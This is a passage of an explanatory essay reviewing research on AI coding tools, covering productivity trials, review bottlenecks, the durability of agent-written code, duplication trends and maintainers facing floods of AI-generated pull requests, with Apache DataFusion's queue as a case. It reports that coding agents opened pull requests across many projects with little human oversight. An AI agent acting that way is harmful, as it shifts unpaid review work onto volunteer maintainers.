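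METR's November tests also suggest that models are weak at tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models have improved at designing evaluations, from clearly below METR's bar a year ago to "borderline above the bar". Training works best where a computer can check the answer. A maintainer can run tests to see whether a date function now handles 29 February, but she can't run a test to decide whether the project should take on a feature a stranger has proposed.

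METR's newest trial, a pilot, avoided the refusal problem by giving everyone AI and the same task, so nobody could choose which tasks to hold back. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working by hand, and a script's running time is very easy to check.

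### What a trial of maintenance would have to measure

Maintainers in the Tidelift survey spent 24% of their time on new code and features. If AI cut that time by 18%, as it did for METR's returning developers, and left the rest unchanged, a maintainer's total working time would fall by about 4%. If writing new code took no time, the total would fall by 24%. A useful trial would therefore also include reading, answering and refusing requests, which take up much of the rest.

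A study of whether AI makes maintainers faster would have to count reviewers' time as well as authors'. METR's first trial counted the author's hours, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, but not the reviewer's own hours. An author who saves an hour by sending a longer patch may add an hour to a colleague's review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that AI agents lengthened review at the companies they studied.

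When an agent works alone, the maintainer's own working time can differ greatly from the time it takes to finish a fix. Suppose a maintainer spends 10 minutes giving an agent a task, the agent runs for three hours, and she spends 25 minutes checking the result. If the fix would have taken her 90 minutes by hand, AI has cut her working time by 61% but made the fix take more than twice as long to arrive. For a volunteer with one free evening, the time saved is what matters, and the delay matters only if a user is waiting. Developers in METR's second trial already had trouble reporting their time for this kind of work, and someone who runs five agents at once can't sensibly divide an evening into tasks. It would be better to measure the total time a maintainer spends on the project in a week and what she produces in that time.

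METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay and fixed tasks, in which it would randomly assign AI access by developer instead of by task. This would stop people from choosing which tasks to enter, but more developers would refuse to take part, since half would have to work without AI altogether. METR has also analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) uses public project records to compare 669 developers, before and after agents arrived in their projects, with 228 developers in projects that showed no agent activity. The first group's coding effort stayed level, their testing improved somewhat and their pull request descriptions grew by 77%. Reviews became faster and less detailed in both groups, so anyone looking only at the first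 group would have attributed that change to agents. However, some of the 228 may also have used agents, since many people do so without leaving a trace.

A trial of maintenance could include every incoming pull request and randomly assign the maintainer to read each one alone or after an AI review like the one de Icaza uses. She wouldn't choose which requests arrive, so she couldn't hold any back. She could also keep using AI tools to write her own code, which might persuade more people to take part. The trial would need many participants, because METR's first interval was 37 percentage points wide with 246 tasks, and halving the width takes about four times as many tasks. It would also have to record whether each merged change later caused trouble, because a maintainer could accept a plausible but wrong date fix in ten minutes and the bug might not appear until the next leap year.

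## What happens after the code is written: review, rework and duplication

When one programmer starts writing code faster, her colleagues have to deal with the extra code, so a trial that measures only individuals misses part of the effect. The economists Chen and Stratton looked for that part in records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover about 300 million work events from 700,000 workers at 718 companies, from January 2021 to March 2026. They include code changes on GitHub, tasks in Jira (a program for tracking work), meetings, staff lists and AI tool use, so Chen and Stratton could follow work from the first line of code to the finished feature.

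### 718 companies before and after adoption

The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change at a company after it adopts a tool and subtracts the change over the same months at companies that haven't adopted one. The difference is the tool's effect, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

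Chen and Stratton defend that condition by arguing that security checks, legal approval and pilots make buying software take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast each company is growing. This is reasonable, though a company that expects a busy year may also rush the purchase.

They estimated the effects of assistants, which suggest code while a programmer works, separately from those of agents.

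| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant, at most 12% |
| Employment, all staff | no significant change | about zero, a fall of at most 2.9% |
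| Employment, engineers | no significant change | about zero, a fall of at most 13.8% |

With agents, companies produced about a fifth more pull requests, but the number of Jira tasks and whole projects or features they finished grew by at most about half as much, and perhaps not at all. Engineers close a Jira task once its code is in use. Bigger tasks could have hidden real growth, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found that the average predicted time hadn't changed.

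These effects on coding are smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found for individual developers, partly because Chen and Stratton measured adoption by company. In their analysis on Jellyfish's website, they counted a company as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, so the average includes staff who seldom open the tool.

The narrow range for employment covers all staff, whom Chen and Stratton counted from LinkedIn profiles. If engineers make up 15% of a company's staff, cutting 13.8% of them would shrink total staff by only 2.1%, well within that range. The result is hard to reconcile with a collapse in engineering jobs by early 2026, but it doesn't rule out a cut of that size. The period is also short, since few companies had used agents for much more than a year when the data ended.

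### One faster stage

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. To keep up with 23% more pull requests in the same hours, reviewers would have had to spend 19% less time on each. In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI can change both how much code engineers write and how good it is. More code gives reviewers more to read, and worse code takes longer to review.

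The example of a small team shows how much this can matter. Five engineers have 200 working hours a week. Each change takes 10 hours to write, 4 to review and 6 to test and release, so they finish 10 changes a week. In one of the table's last two columns, anyone can review. In the other, a single senior engineer does all the reviewing, which takes up her 40-hour week.

| Case | Writing (hours) | Review (hours) | Testing and release (hours) | Changes a week, anyone reviews | Changes a week, one reviewer |
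|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| AI halves writing time | 5 | 4 | 6 | 13.3 | 10 |
| AI halves writing time, reviews take longer | 5 | 6 | 6 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| Writing takes no time | 0 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

Halving the writing time raises output by a third if anyone can review, but doesn't change it if only one person can. In that case, the other four engineers spend 60 hours a week testing and releasing 10 changes, and could write 20 new ones in their remaining 100 hours, so the queue would grow by 10 changes a week. In the third row, the team with one reviewer finishes a third less than it did without AI, even though everyone except the reviewer is working faster. Most companies are somewhere between the two columns, since a colleague can take over routine reviews but not reviews of code that only one person understands.

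Code changes also spend much of their time waiting. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* includes an example from DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, in which a change needed 24.5 hours of work and spent 92.5 hours waiting between steps. Halving the work would shorten the total by about 10%. LinearB, which sells software for managing this process, analysed more than 8 million pull requests for its 2026 benchmarks report. AI-assisted pull requests were 2.6 times as large as those written without AI, and pull requests from AI agents waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer. Reviewers may be putting off large pull requests or reviewing their colleagues' first.

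Other researchers have found the same pattern with different methods. Baolin and Harvey interviewed software engineers at large companies for *Balancing AI tensions* and found that the time people saved writing code often went into checking it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the number of projects rose by 50%, far less than commits but more than releases. Their data come from GitHub developers and Chen and Stratton's from companies, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to explain both results.

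Companies can try to speed up review by letting agents do some of it. Osmani reports in *Agentic Code Review*, citing GitHub, that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site. If agents halved the 6 hours of review in the table's third row, the team with one reviewer would finish 13.3 changes a week instead of 6.7, as long as the others could write enough changes to keep her busy. In the companies Chen and Stratton studied, review still got slower on balance.

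### Does agent-written code last?

Review is only part of the work, because someone has to maintain the code for as long as it is in use. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, collected 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025. Five agents opened about 91,000 of them, and people opened the rest. They then took 1,560 commits from each agent and from people, all from merged pull requests, and checked what had happened to the added lines after three days, one week and three weeks.

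After three days, every added line was still intact in nearly half of the human commits and in a smaller share of each agent's. The gap was small. In a random pair of one human and one agent commit, the human one would have lasted better 53% to 57% of the time, depending on the agent, with ties split evenly.

Some of that gap may come from size. The median human pull request changed about 60 lines and the median one from Claude Code changed 376, and a bigger change has more lines that someone might edit. If every line had the same 0.5% chance of changing within three weeks, a 60-line commit would have a 74% chance of remaining unchanged and a 376-line commit only 15%. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because agents' code also had higher churn, which Popescu and colleagues calculated as a share of the lines changed. Most of the differences in churn were also small.

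In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed code for much longer and got a different answer. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, comparing agents with people working on the same projects. They followed every line for at least five months, until the end of 2025. By then, someone had changed or deleted 34.5% of the lines written by people and 24.1% of those written by agents that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex. For Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous software engineer, the figure was 38.0%.

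When every pull request counts equally, an agent's line was 17% less likely to be changed at any given moment than a human line in the same project. When every line counts equally, the difference isn't significant, because a few very large pull requests dominate the result. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody touches. In that case, 91% of the lines have changed, but they all come from one pull request.

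*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (November 2026), by the same team, repeats the comparison in 88 ways, varying choices such as what counts as a change and how to track a line of code that moves. The supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and less long in one, while the other 19 showed no difference. For Devin, 40 of 44 showed no difference. The team also re-ran five other groups' methods, including Popescu and colleagues', on its own data and could alter each result by changing a single choice. Overall, this work gives little support to the idea that agents write throwaway code.

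However, developers leave code alone not only when it works, but also when nobody uses it or nobody understands it well enough to risk changing it. The reasons for later changes are more informative, but the evidence on them conflicts. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers replaced agents' lines about as often as human-written ones, but they corrected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, mostly to fix bugs.

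Researchers usually have to infer whether a change was a bug fix from a short commit message, so the classification is open to interpretation. When Rahman and colleagues had language models classify the changes, the models labeled about one in four as bug fixes in both agent-written and human-written code. They also re-ran Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and found that the result depended on how they classified the commits. Xia and Miller had checked their own classifications against 100 commits and found close agreement, so the question remains unsettled.

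Both teams found that people were doing most of the upkeep of agent-written code as of late 2025. People made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent-written code in Rahman and colleagues' data, and more than half of the bug fixes to it in Xia and Miller's. When agents did make changes, they were nearly always changing their own code. Devin usually did so within a few days, often to finish the original job.

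### Projects after they adopt AI

Tracking lines can't show whether a whole project gets harder to work on. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this for Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's first trial used. It used difference-in-differences to compare 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 matched projects that hadn't.

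In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines as expected. That gain had disappeared after two months, but the extra faults remained. SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems and scores how hard it is to follow, gave 30% more warnings and a 42% higher complexity score than He and colleagues would have expected without Cursor. Both effects were stronger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor settings wrote at least 80% of the commits.

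These figures are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise when a project has more code. He and colleagues therefore fitted another model that adjusted for size. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. Most of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code, and a smaller part from code that was harder to follow for its size. The adjustment probably understates the extra work for maintainers a little, because an agent that writes 200 lines where 100 would do scores no worse per line, but a maintainer has twice as much to read.

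The growing complexity alone can't explain the lost speed. According to He and colleagues' estimates, complexity would have had to triple, or warnings rise fivefold, to cancel the gain, and neither came close. They think many developers tried Cursor on jobs it did well, became frustrated when it struggled with harder ones, and used it less. The study covers tools from 2024 and early 2025, so it is less useful for judging the quality of code from current agents than for understanding what happens when code accumulates faster than people check it.

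Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, used more recent data, up to March 2026. They collected saved conversations between developers and AI tools from 1,240 open-source projects, and could compare activity before and after the first conversation for 608. Average commits per month fell from 19.2 to 7.7. In a subset of 114 more established projects, activity rose briefly after adoption and then declined. The share of commits that modified tests and the share of automatic checks that failed hardly changed. Bug fixes grew from 9.6% to 16.9% of commits, but mainly because other kinds of commits declined.

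Among projects that resolved user-reported issues both before and after adoption, the average time to close one rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days. Developers may have neglected these issues, or they may now have an agent fix the easy bugs on the spot, so that only the hard ones become issues. Fang and colleagues can't tell which, and they had no comparison group of projects without AI. Many of these projects were young and had only one or two active contributors, and small projects often become inactive whatever tools their owners use. The share of commits linked to a saved conversation also fell, from about a third in the first month to 4% after a year, but some developers may only have stopped saving their conversations.

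### Duplication and refactoring

The best-known warnings about AI and code quality come from GitClear, which sells software that measures developers' work. It has a commercial interest in managers worrying about the quality of AI-written code, and it asked readers for their business contact details in exchange for its *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025). Its datasets are among the largest published, and its chief executive, Bill Harding, has been fairly open about their limits.

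GitClear (2024) analyzed 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. It measured churn, the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks, and projected that churn would double by 2024 compared with 2021. Its report a year later covered 211 million lines. Both reports also counted "moved" lines. According to LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025), these are lines that a programmer rearranges, typically to gather scattered code into a module that other parts of the program can share. This is a form of refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does. According to GitClear's summary, moved lines fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10%, while copied lines rose from 8% to 18%.

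LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports GitClear's latest analysis, done with GitKraken, of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication rose 81% and moved code fell 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year, which GitClear calls legacy refactoring, fell 74%. Code that hides errors without dealing with their cause rose 47%. Some of the measures were levelling off.

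Programmers at ordinary companies are probably moving less code than before, although growth in total output could explain some of the fall in the moved share that GitClear reports. Suppose programmers move 25 of every 100 changed lines. If AI adds 150 lines of new code and they still move 25, the share drops from 25% to 10%, which matches GitClear's figures, even though they refactor as much as before. But total output would have to grow to 2.5 times its earlier level. The 30% growth that Chen and Stratton found would lower the share only to 19%. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study who used every kind of AI tool increased their output by far more than 2.5 times, but they were heavy users.

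It's harder to show that AI caused the 74% drop in legacy refactoring. In the 2026 data, AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of the total. If those commits never touched old code and the rest were unchanged, legacy refactoring would fall by only about a quarter. AI-assisted commits tend to be larger, so they may hold more than a quarter of the changed lines, and some AI-written commits carry no label. Unless these two factors account for the gap, people must also have refactored less when working without AI. The trend has no comparison group, and staff cuts, new projects or a change in GitClear's customers could have contributed. According to Osmani, Harding also accepts that strong developers are more common among heavy AI users, which makes it hard to compare users with non-users.

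He et al. did have a comparison group, and found that duplication rose by only 7%, which wasn't statistically significant. This conflicts with GitClear's finding less than it seems to, because they measured duplication in a project's entire code and GitClear measures it in new changes. If 5% of a project's lines are duplicates, the project grows by a tenth, and 9% of the new lines are duplicates, the overall share rises to about 5.4%, an increase of 7%. An 80% jump in the duplication of new code would therefore barely change the overall share for some time, though the share would keep rising as the old code became a smaller part of the total.

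### Does cheap code keep waste alive?

These findings bear on the argument that AI tools remove the annoyance that used to drive people to fix clumsy systems. That argument depends on distinguishing three things that are easily confused: companies producing more code, the code being worse, and people no longer making the repairs they would once have made.

There is good evidence that there is more code and that it overloads reviewers and makes codebases bigger. The evidence that the code is worse is weaker. The 9% effect on complexity that He and colleagues found is modest and comes from older tools. Researchers disagree about whether agents' code needs more bug fixes, and agents' code lasts about as long as human code. None of this establishes that people have stopped reforming wasteful systems.

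Of the evidence here, only GitClear's falling refactoring figures bear directly on missed repairs. They fit the argument, since programmers who no longer mind working in messy code would move less of it and leave old code alone. They would also fit a simpler explanation, that programmers are too busy adding or reviewing new features to tidy anything, as many already were. One senior developer told Anderson and colleagues that "no one fixes the technical debt", which causes more emergencies, which leave no time to fix it. Telling the two explanations apart would require asking programmers why they left a clumsy piece of code alone, or following particular chores to see whether teams with AI got rid of them later than teams without it.

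The drop in refactoring is also less harmful than it looks from the percentages. Robredo, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the ripple effects of refactoring*, found that the effects of most refactorings last for fewer than ten later changes to the code. If so, the effects of much of the lost refactoring would have worn off anyway. The losses that matter would be the few large changes, such as replacing twenty copies of a calculation with one shared library, and a count of moved lines can't distinguish those from minor rearrangement.

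Agents could make up for some of this by doing the clean-ups themselves, and there are signs that they do when asked. Popescu and colleagues cite a study of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Many of the pull requests were for refactoring, documentation or tests, and maintainers merged nearly 55% of the 567 without asking for any revision. Anderson and colleagues report that Morgan Stanley built its own AI tool to help translate old code because the models on sale in 2025 weren't good enough. Google's migrations are a bigger example, and they halved the time for one large job, though the company had already decided that the work had to be done.

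If agents were tidying up on a large scale without such orders, they would be changing a lot of code that people wrote. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents made only 3.1% of the commits that changed human-written code, or 5.5% if commits naming an agent as co-author are included. Those data stop at the end of 2025, cover only recently written human code, and miss commits by unlabelled agents. GitClear's data run into 2026 and include older code. Widespread clean-ups by agents should have increased legacy refactoring there, but it was still far below its 2023 level. As of mid-2026, then, programmers had a tool that could do much of their overdue tidying, but they were mostly using it to write new code.

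## Do AI-made contributions help volunteers or swamp them?

Programmers also send some of this new code to other people's projects. Someone with a coding agent can send the date package a fix for the 29 February bug, or just as easily have the agent look for something to fix in twenty packages they have never used. Either way, maintainers have to decide what to do with the contributions, often in their spare time. De Icaza finds such contributions worth having for SwiftTerm. Other maintainers' experiences vary widely and changed quickly during 2026.

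### When effort filtered contributions

Outsiders used to have to learn a project's language, layout and rules before they could submit a change that looked plausible. This limited the number of submissions and gave maintainers some information about the sender. Andrew Lamb (2026), who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a program that runs database queries, writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that he used to take the work behind a pull request as evidence that its author cared about the project. He felt he owed that person a review.

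AI coding agents do most of the contributor's work, but reviewers still have to check the result. In *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, Saffron, who works on the forum software Discourse, describes a contributor who spends a few minutes on prompts and an engineer who then spends hours or even days working out what the code does. He doesn't mind such code as a demonstration of an idea, but he objects when people submit it as finished work.

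The effort of writing a pull request used to discourage people from sending ones that were unlikely to be merged. Suppose, as an invented example, that a merged pull request in a well-known project is worth 10 hours of work to a programmer who wants it on her record. If it takes her 5 hours to write, she should try only when she thinks the chance of a merge is above one half. If an agent cuts her time to 5 minutes, it is worth trying at any chance above one in 120. A review takes the maintainer an hour in both cases, so the maintainer's review time per merged change could rise from at most about 2 hours to as many as 120 for the least promising pull requests. Most AI-assisted contributions are far better than that, but the sender no longer has the same reason to hold back the hopeless ones.

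Reviewing was also more rewarding when contributors had put in effort. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes people who mentor newcomers to open source. One used to enjoy reviewing first attempts, mistakes included, because they came from a genuine effort to learn. Another used to be able to tell from a patch what its author had misunderstood, and says that AI now hides those gaps.

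### Why people send them

Some contributors use the software and want it to work, like the people who send fixes to de Icaza, while others want the credit. Lerner and Tirole explained in 2002 why open code is a good advertisement for a programmer, and GitHub has since made that code easier to see by listing each user's contributions on a public profile. According to the research reviewed in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), employers look at these profiles when they hire, and contributors do more visible work as a job search approaches. Teachers also encourage students to contribute for the sake of their careers. *The Open Source Resume* (2025) comes from the organisers of a programme that has guided thousands of students through their first contributions, partly to improve their job prospects.

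The signal is easy to fake because employers don't examine it closely. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) describes interviews in which Marlow and Dabbish asked managers and developers how they used GitHub profiles in hiring. Employers considered years of commitment to a project, or work on a prestigious one, a reliable signal, but they looked only at what they could check quickly. An AI agent can't give a developer a ten-year record, but it can get her name onto a famous project's contributor list by correcting a comment, and a recruiter in a hurry may not look at what she changed. The temptation to do this is probably strongest for beginners, if Raymond and Dillon are right that AI has cut large companies' junior hiring.

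Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes a contributor with almost no activity on GitHub since 2018 who suddenly sent three pull requests to a project Neil maintains, correcting spelling and grammar in comments. Anthropic's Claude had made the changes and was listed as co-author. Neil thinks the contributor wanted something to put on a CV. The changes were correct and harmless, but he closed all three without comment because he didn't want a place on the contributor list to become a reward for asking an AI to fix typos. He suspects that some security reports have the same motive, since the public record of a vulnerability usually credits whoever reported it.

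Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws, offer money as well as credit. In a Reddit thread that Afroz and colleagues collected, one commenter warned that attackers also build up realistic profiles so that projects will trust their code later. Lamb, however, thinks most of the people who overload his project mean well, and that a prompt like "find and fix bugs in open source projects" doesn't look harmful to the person typing it.

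### The year 2025 against a forecast

Maintainers who feel swamped are more likely to write about it than those who don't, so their complaints can't show how common the problem is. Afroz and colleagues looked for it in project records instead. They started from a directory of projects that welcome newcomers and kept 294 active ones with at least 5,000 stars. After removing accounts labelled as bots, they had about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues from 2023 to 2025.

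They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, projected it through 2025 and treated the gap between the forecast and the actual figures as the effect of AI. They also separated one-time contributors, who sent a project a single pull request or issue, from everyone else.

| 2025 compared with the forecast | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
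|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a week | +6.8% (about 520) | +6.9% (497) | +5.8% (25) |
| Merge rate | −1.1% | −3.5% | −18.2% |
| Issues a week | −8.1% (−431) | −12.4% (−453) | +4.0% (58), not significant |
| Share of issues completed | −3.4% | −8.1% | −10.3% |

The most striking result is the 18.2% relative fall in the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests. Maintainers merged roughly 41% of them, about 9 percentage points below the forecast of about 50%.

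One-time contributors added little to each project's workload, though. Their 25 extra pull requests a week were spread over 294 projects, an average of one more per project every 12 weeks. Even counting the lower merge rate, each project rejected only about one more every five or six weeks than it otherwise would have. Recurring contributors sent nearly all of the increase. They include the maintainers and any company staff who work on the project, and the increase may largely come from these people working faster, as in the companies that Chen and Stratton studied. But the category also includes any stranger who sends a project two or more pull requests, so a person whose agent opened a dozen in one afternoon would count as recurring.

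A single project may account for much of the rise. Kibana, a data exploration tool from the company Elastic, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 a week equals about a third of the whole excess in the sample.

The study has no comparison group of projects that AI didn't reach, so other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth, could account for part of the effect. Afroz and colleagues tested the method by pretending that the change had come in January 2024. They found no significant effect on pull requests at that false date, which is reassuring. They did find one on issues, so the way people used issues was already changing before 2025, and the issue rows of the table are weak evidence. They ran this test only on the totals for all contributors, so the 18.2% figure hasn't been checked in the same way.

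They had also predicted that issues would increase, but issues fell. One possible reason is that people who would once have complained now send a fix, as de Icaza and Neil report. The failed test makes this hard to confirm.

The estimated falls in merge rates are also slightly inconsistent. The rate fell by about 3 points for recurring contributors and about 9 for one-time contributors, so the overall rate should have fallen by about 3 points, but the separate estimate for all contributors is a fall of about 1 point. Afroz and colleagues forecast each series separately, so the estimates need not agree. The overall rate probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain by a factor of about three. A lower merge rate could mean that contributions got worse, or equally that busy maintainers had become quicker to reject people they didn't know.

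The data also end in December 2025, before the surge in agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2026.

### What maintainers mark as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub projects for pull requests with a term such as "slop" or "AI spam" in a label or the title. They included titles because annoyed maintainers sometimes rename pull requests. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, all opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

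Until the late summer of 2025, there were never more than five AI-made contributions a month. There were 50 in October and 62 in January 2026, then a peak of 342 in May, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 contributions. They closed the rest after a median of about six and a half hours, usually with one comment or none.

Most of these pull requests were small. The median one added 33 lines and deleted 2, so unreadable patches of several thousand lines were the exception. Two thirds were linked to an issue, which is good practice. Only 13.9% of the senders disclosed that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so when a maintainer asked. Just 4.1% protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their work. The 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which sent only one, though one account sent 52.

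Raskin and colleagues read the discussions and sorted the maintainers' reasons. A pull request could have several, and these were the most common.

| Reason the maintainer gave | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| It looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The change was pointless | 92 |
| Broke the project's other contribution rules | 88 |
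| The author's profile was suspicious | 82 |
| Duplicated another pull request | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| The fix was wrong | 64 |

By Raskin and colleagues' own count, about a quarter of the pull requests got no explanation, although they write that most got none. Of those 439 pull requests, 339 were in two projects, transformers (Hugging Face's library for running AI models) and click (a Python library for building command-line programs). In the other projects, about one in ten got no explanation. The researchers think fatigue may explain the lack of replies, though some maintainers may have a policy of not replying.

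Maintainers could have made several of these judgements without reading the code. Skipping the code saves them some of the time they lose to AI, but they risk rejecting good work from a beginner whose writing sounds like a machine's.

The study describes the flagged cases well but is a poor guide to the scale of the problem. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and half of those projects had four or fewer. The same two projects account for about 42% of the total. Other maintainers may close slop without labelling it, so the researchers call their count a lower bound. Part of the rise must come from the spread of the word "slop", which few people used in this way in 2024.

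Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a survey report by Boysel and Lai that Red Hat sponsored, puts low-quality AI contributions at one in four incoming pull requests. The 294 projects in Afroz and colleagues' sample received about 35,000 pull requests a month in 2025. If a quarter of those were slop, these projects would have had nearly 9,000 such pull requests a month, compared with the 335 that Raskin and colleagues found across 10,000 projects in July 2026. Labels surely miss most of the slop. But the survey figure is an average of maintainers' guesses about their own queues, and tiresome pull requests are easier to remember than routine ones.

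LF Research, part of the Linux Foundation, surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The foundation's announcement, *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, reports that 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those in large projects, said contributions had grown since generative AI arrived. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimated share of slop was 31%, and burnout had replaced code quality as the maintainers' main worry. Large projects have more people to share the work, but they also attract more of it, and the extra people evidently don't protect them.

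The same survey contains the best evidence that AI helps volunteers. Carter writes, in a blog post with the same title as the report, that 71% of maintainers said AI made it easier to contribute. Zorz reports that respondents who used AI said it roughly halved their coding time and cut their review time by more than 40%, and that three in four maintainers used it to help vet incoming submissions. Yet 64% of maintainers of large projects told the Linux Foundation that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer.

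Both statements can be true, since AI may speed up a given review while the changes themselves get harder to review. If AI cuts the time for each review by 40%, a project can handle two thirds more pull requests in the same hours. If pull requests also become hard enough to take 50% longer to review, the project can handle only 11% more. That would have covered the 6.8% rise in Afroz and colleagues' sample, but not a doubling. The 40% is also somewhat doubtful, because the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

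The contributors' answers are hard to reconcile with what maintainers see. Six in ten said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it. About one in five said they never mention that they used AI. People who answer a Linux Foundation survey are probably more careful than the average contributor, and someone running an agent across twenty projects is unlikely to have filled it in.

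### DataFusion's queue

The volume did multiply at Apache DataFusion, which had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request there more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some had sent over 500. Lamb infers that most of the new ones came from short prompts, with little human checking. He can't prove it, but the inference is plausible because nobody checks 500 pull requests closely.

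The load also delayed testing. DataFusion used to run its automatic tests on every proposed change within a minute or two, on capacity that the Apache Software Foundation shares among its projects. On some days in the autumn, a test job waited more than seven hours to start.

In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), posted in October, Lamb writes that many newcomers described their code at length but said little about the problem it was meant to solve. When he commented, he often got what looked like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He learned little from these exchanges and doubted that the contributors learned any more. He could prompt an agent himself, so a contributor who only passed messages between him and an agent added work but no value.

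Lamb used to put newcomers first, because the project was short of programmers and teaching people would help it in the future. By October, the project had far more code than it could review. Because he was giving time to newcomers, established contributors sometimes waited weeks for a review, and larger jobs, such as improving the order in which DataFusion combines tables, moved slowly. He admits that his habit of starting too many things at once was partly to blame. He now gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that another contributor has already approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He knows this makes it harder for newcomers to build up the record he asks for.

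DataFusion also changed its procedures in ways that shift some of the burden back to contributors. Those without permission to merge may have only three pull requests open at a time, so they have to choose the ones that matter. The project asks agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those that arrive without it. A script labels the accounts that send the most, and maintainers close these people's pull requests when they don't answer comments or answer with raw agent output. Tests now run on the contributors' own GitHub allowance, which brought the project's waiting time back to minutes.

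Lamb also began to request changes much more often, even on pull requests that someone else had already approved, because he saw maintainers approving code apparently based only on an agent's review. In one case he asked an author to read the generated comments and rewrite them in his own words, and the patch shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another patch shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and the shorter version made the changes in behavior clear.

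A third example relates to the argument that waste persists when code is easy to produce. Several people sent patches to the part of DataFusion that plans subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. Each patch added a special case for one new kind of query and introduced bugs that gave wrong results elsewhere. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began work on a proper design for the general case. Without agents, fewer people would have managed a patch and more would have had to ask for the general solution. The maintainers changed course because a reviewer had the authority to refuse further special cases, and he had to read several before he saw the pattern.

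In December, Lamb reported that the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and he didn't expect that to change. DataFusion had enough code but too few reviewers. A queue of 500 pull requests would help a project that had enough people to review them, and Lamb credits his old habit of patient reviewing with helping to build the community that could supply those reviewers.

### curl, from invented flaws to real ones

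Security reports are a harder test of whether contributions help, because maintainers can't safely skip them. The best-documented case is curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has been writing about its security reports since before AI changed them.

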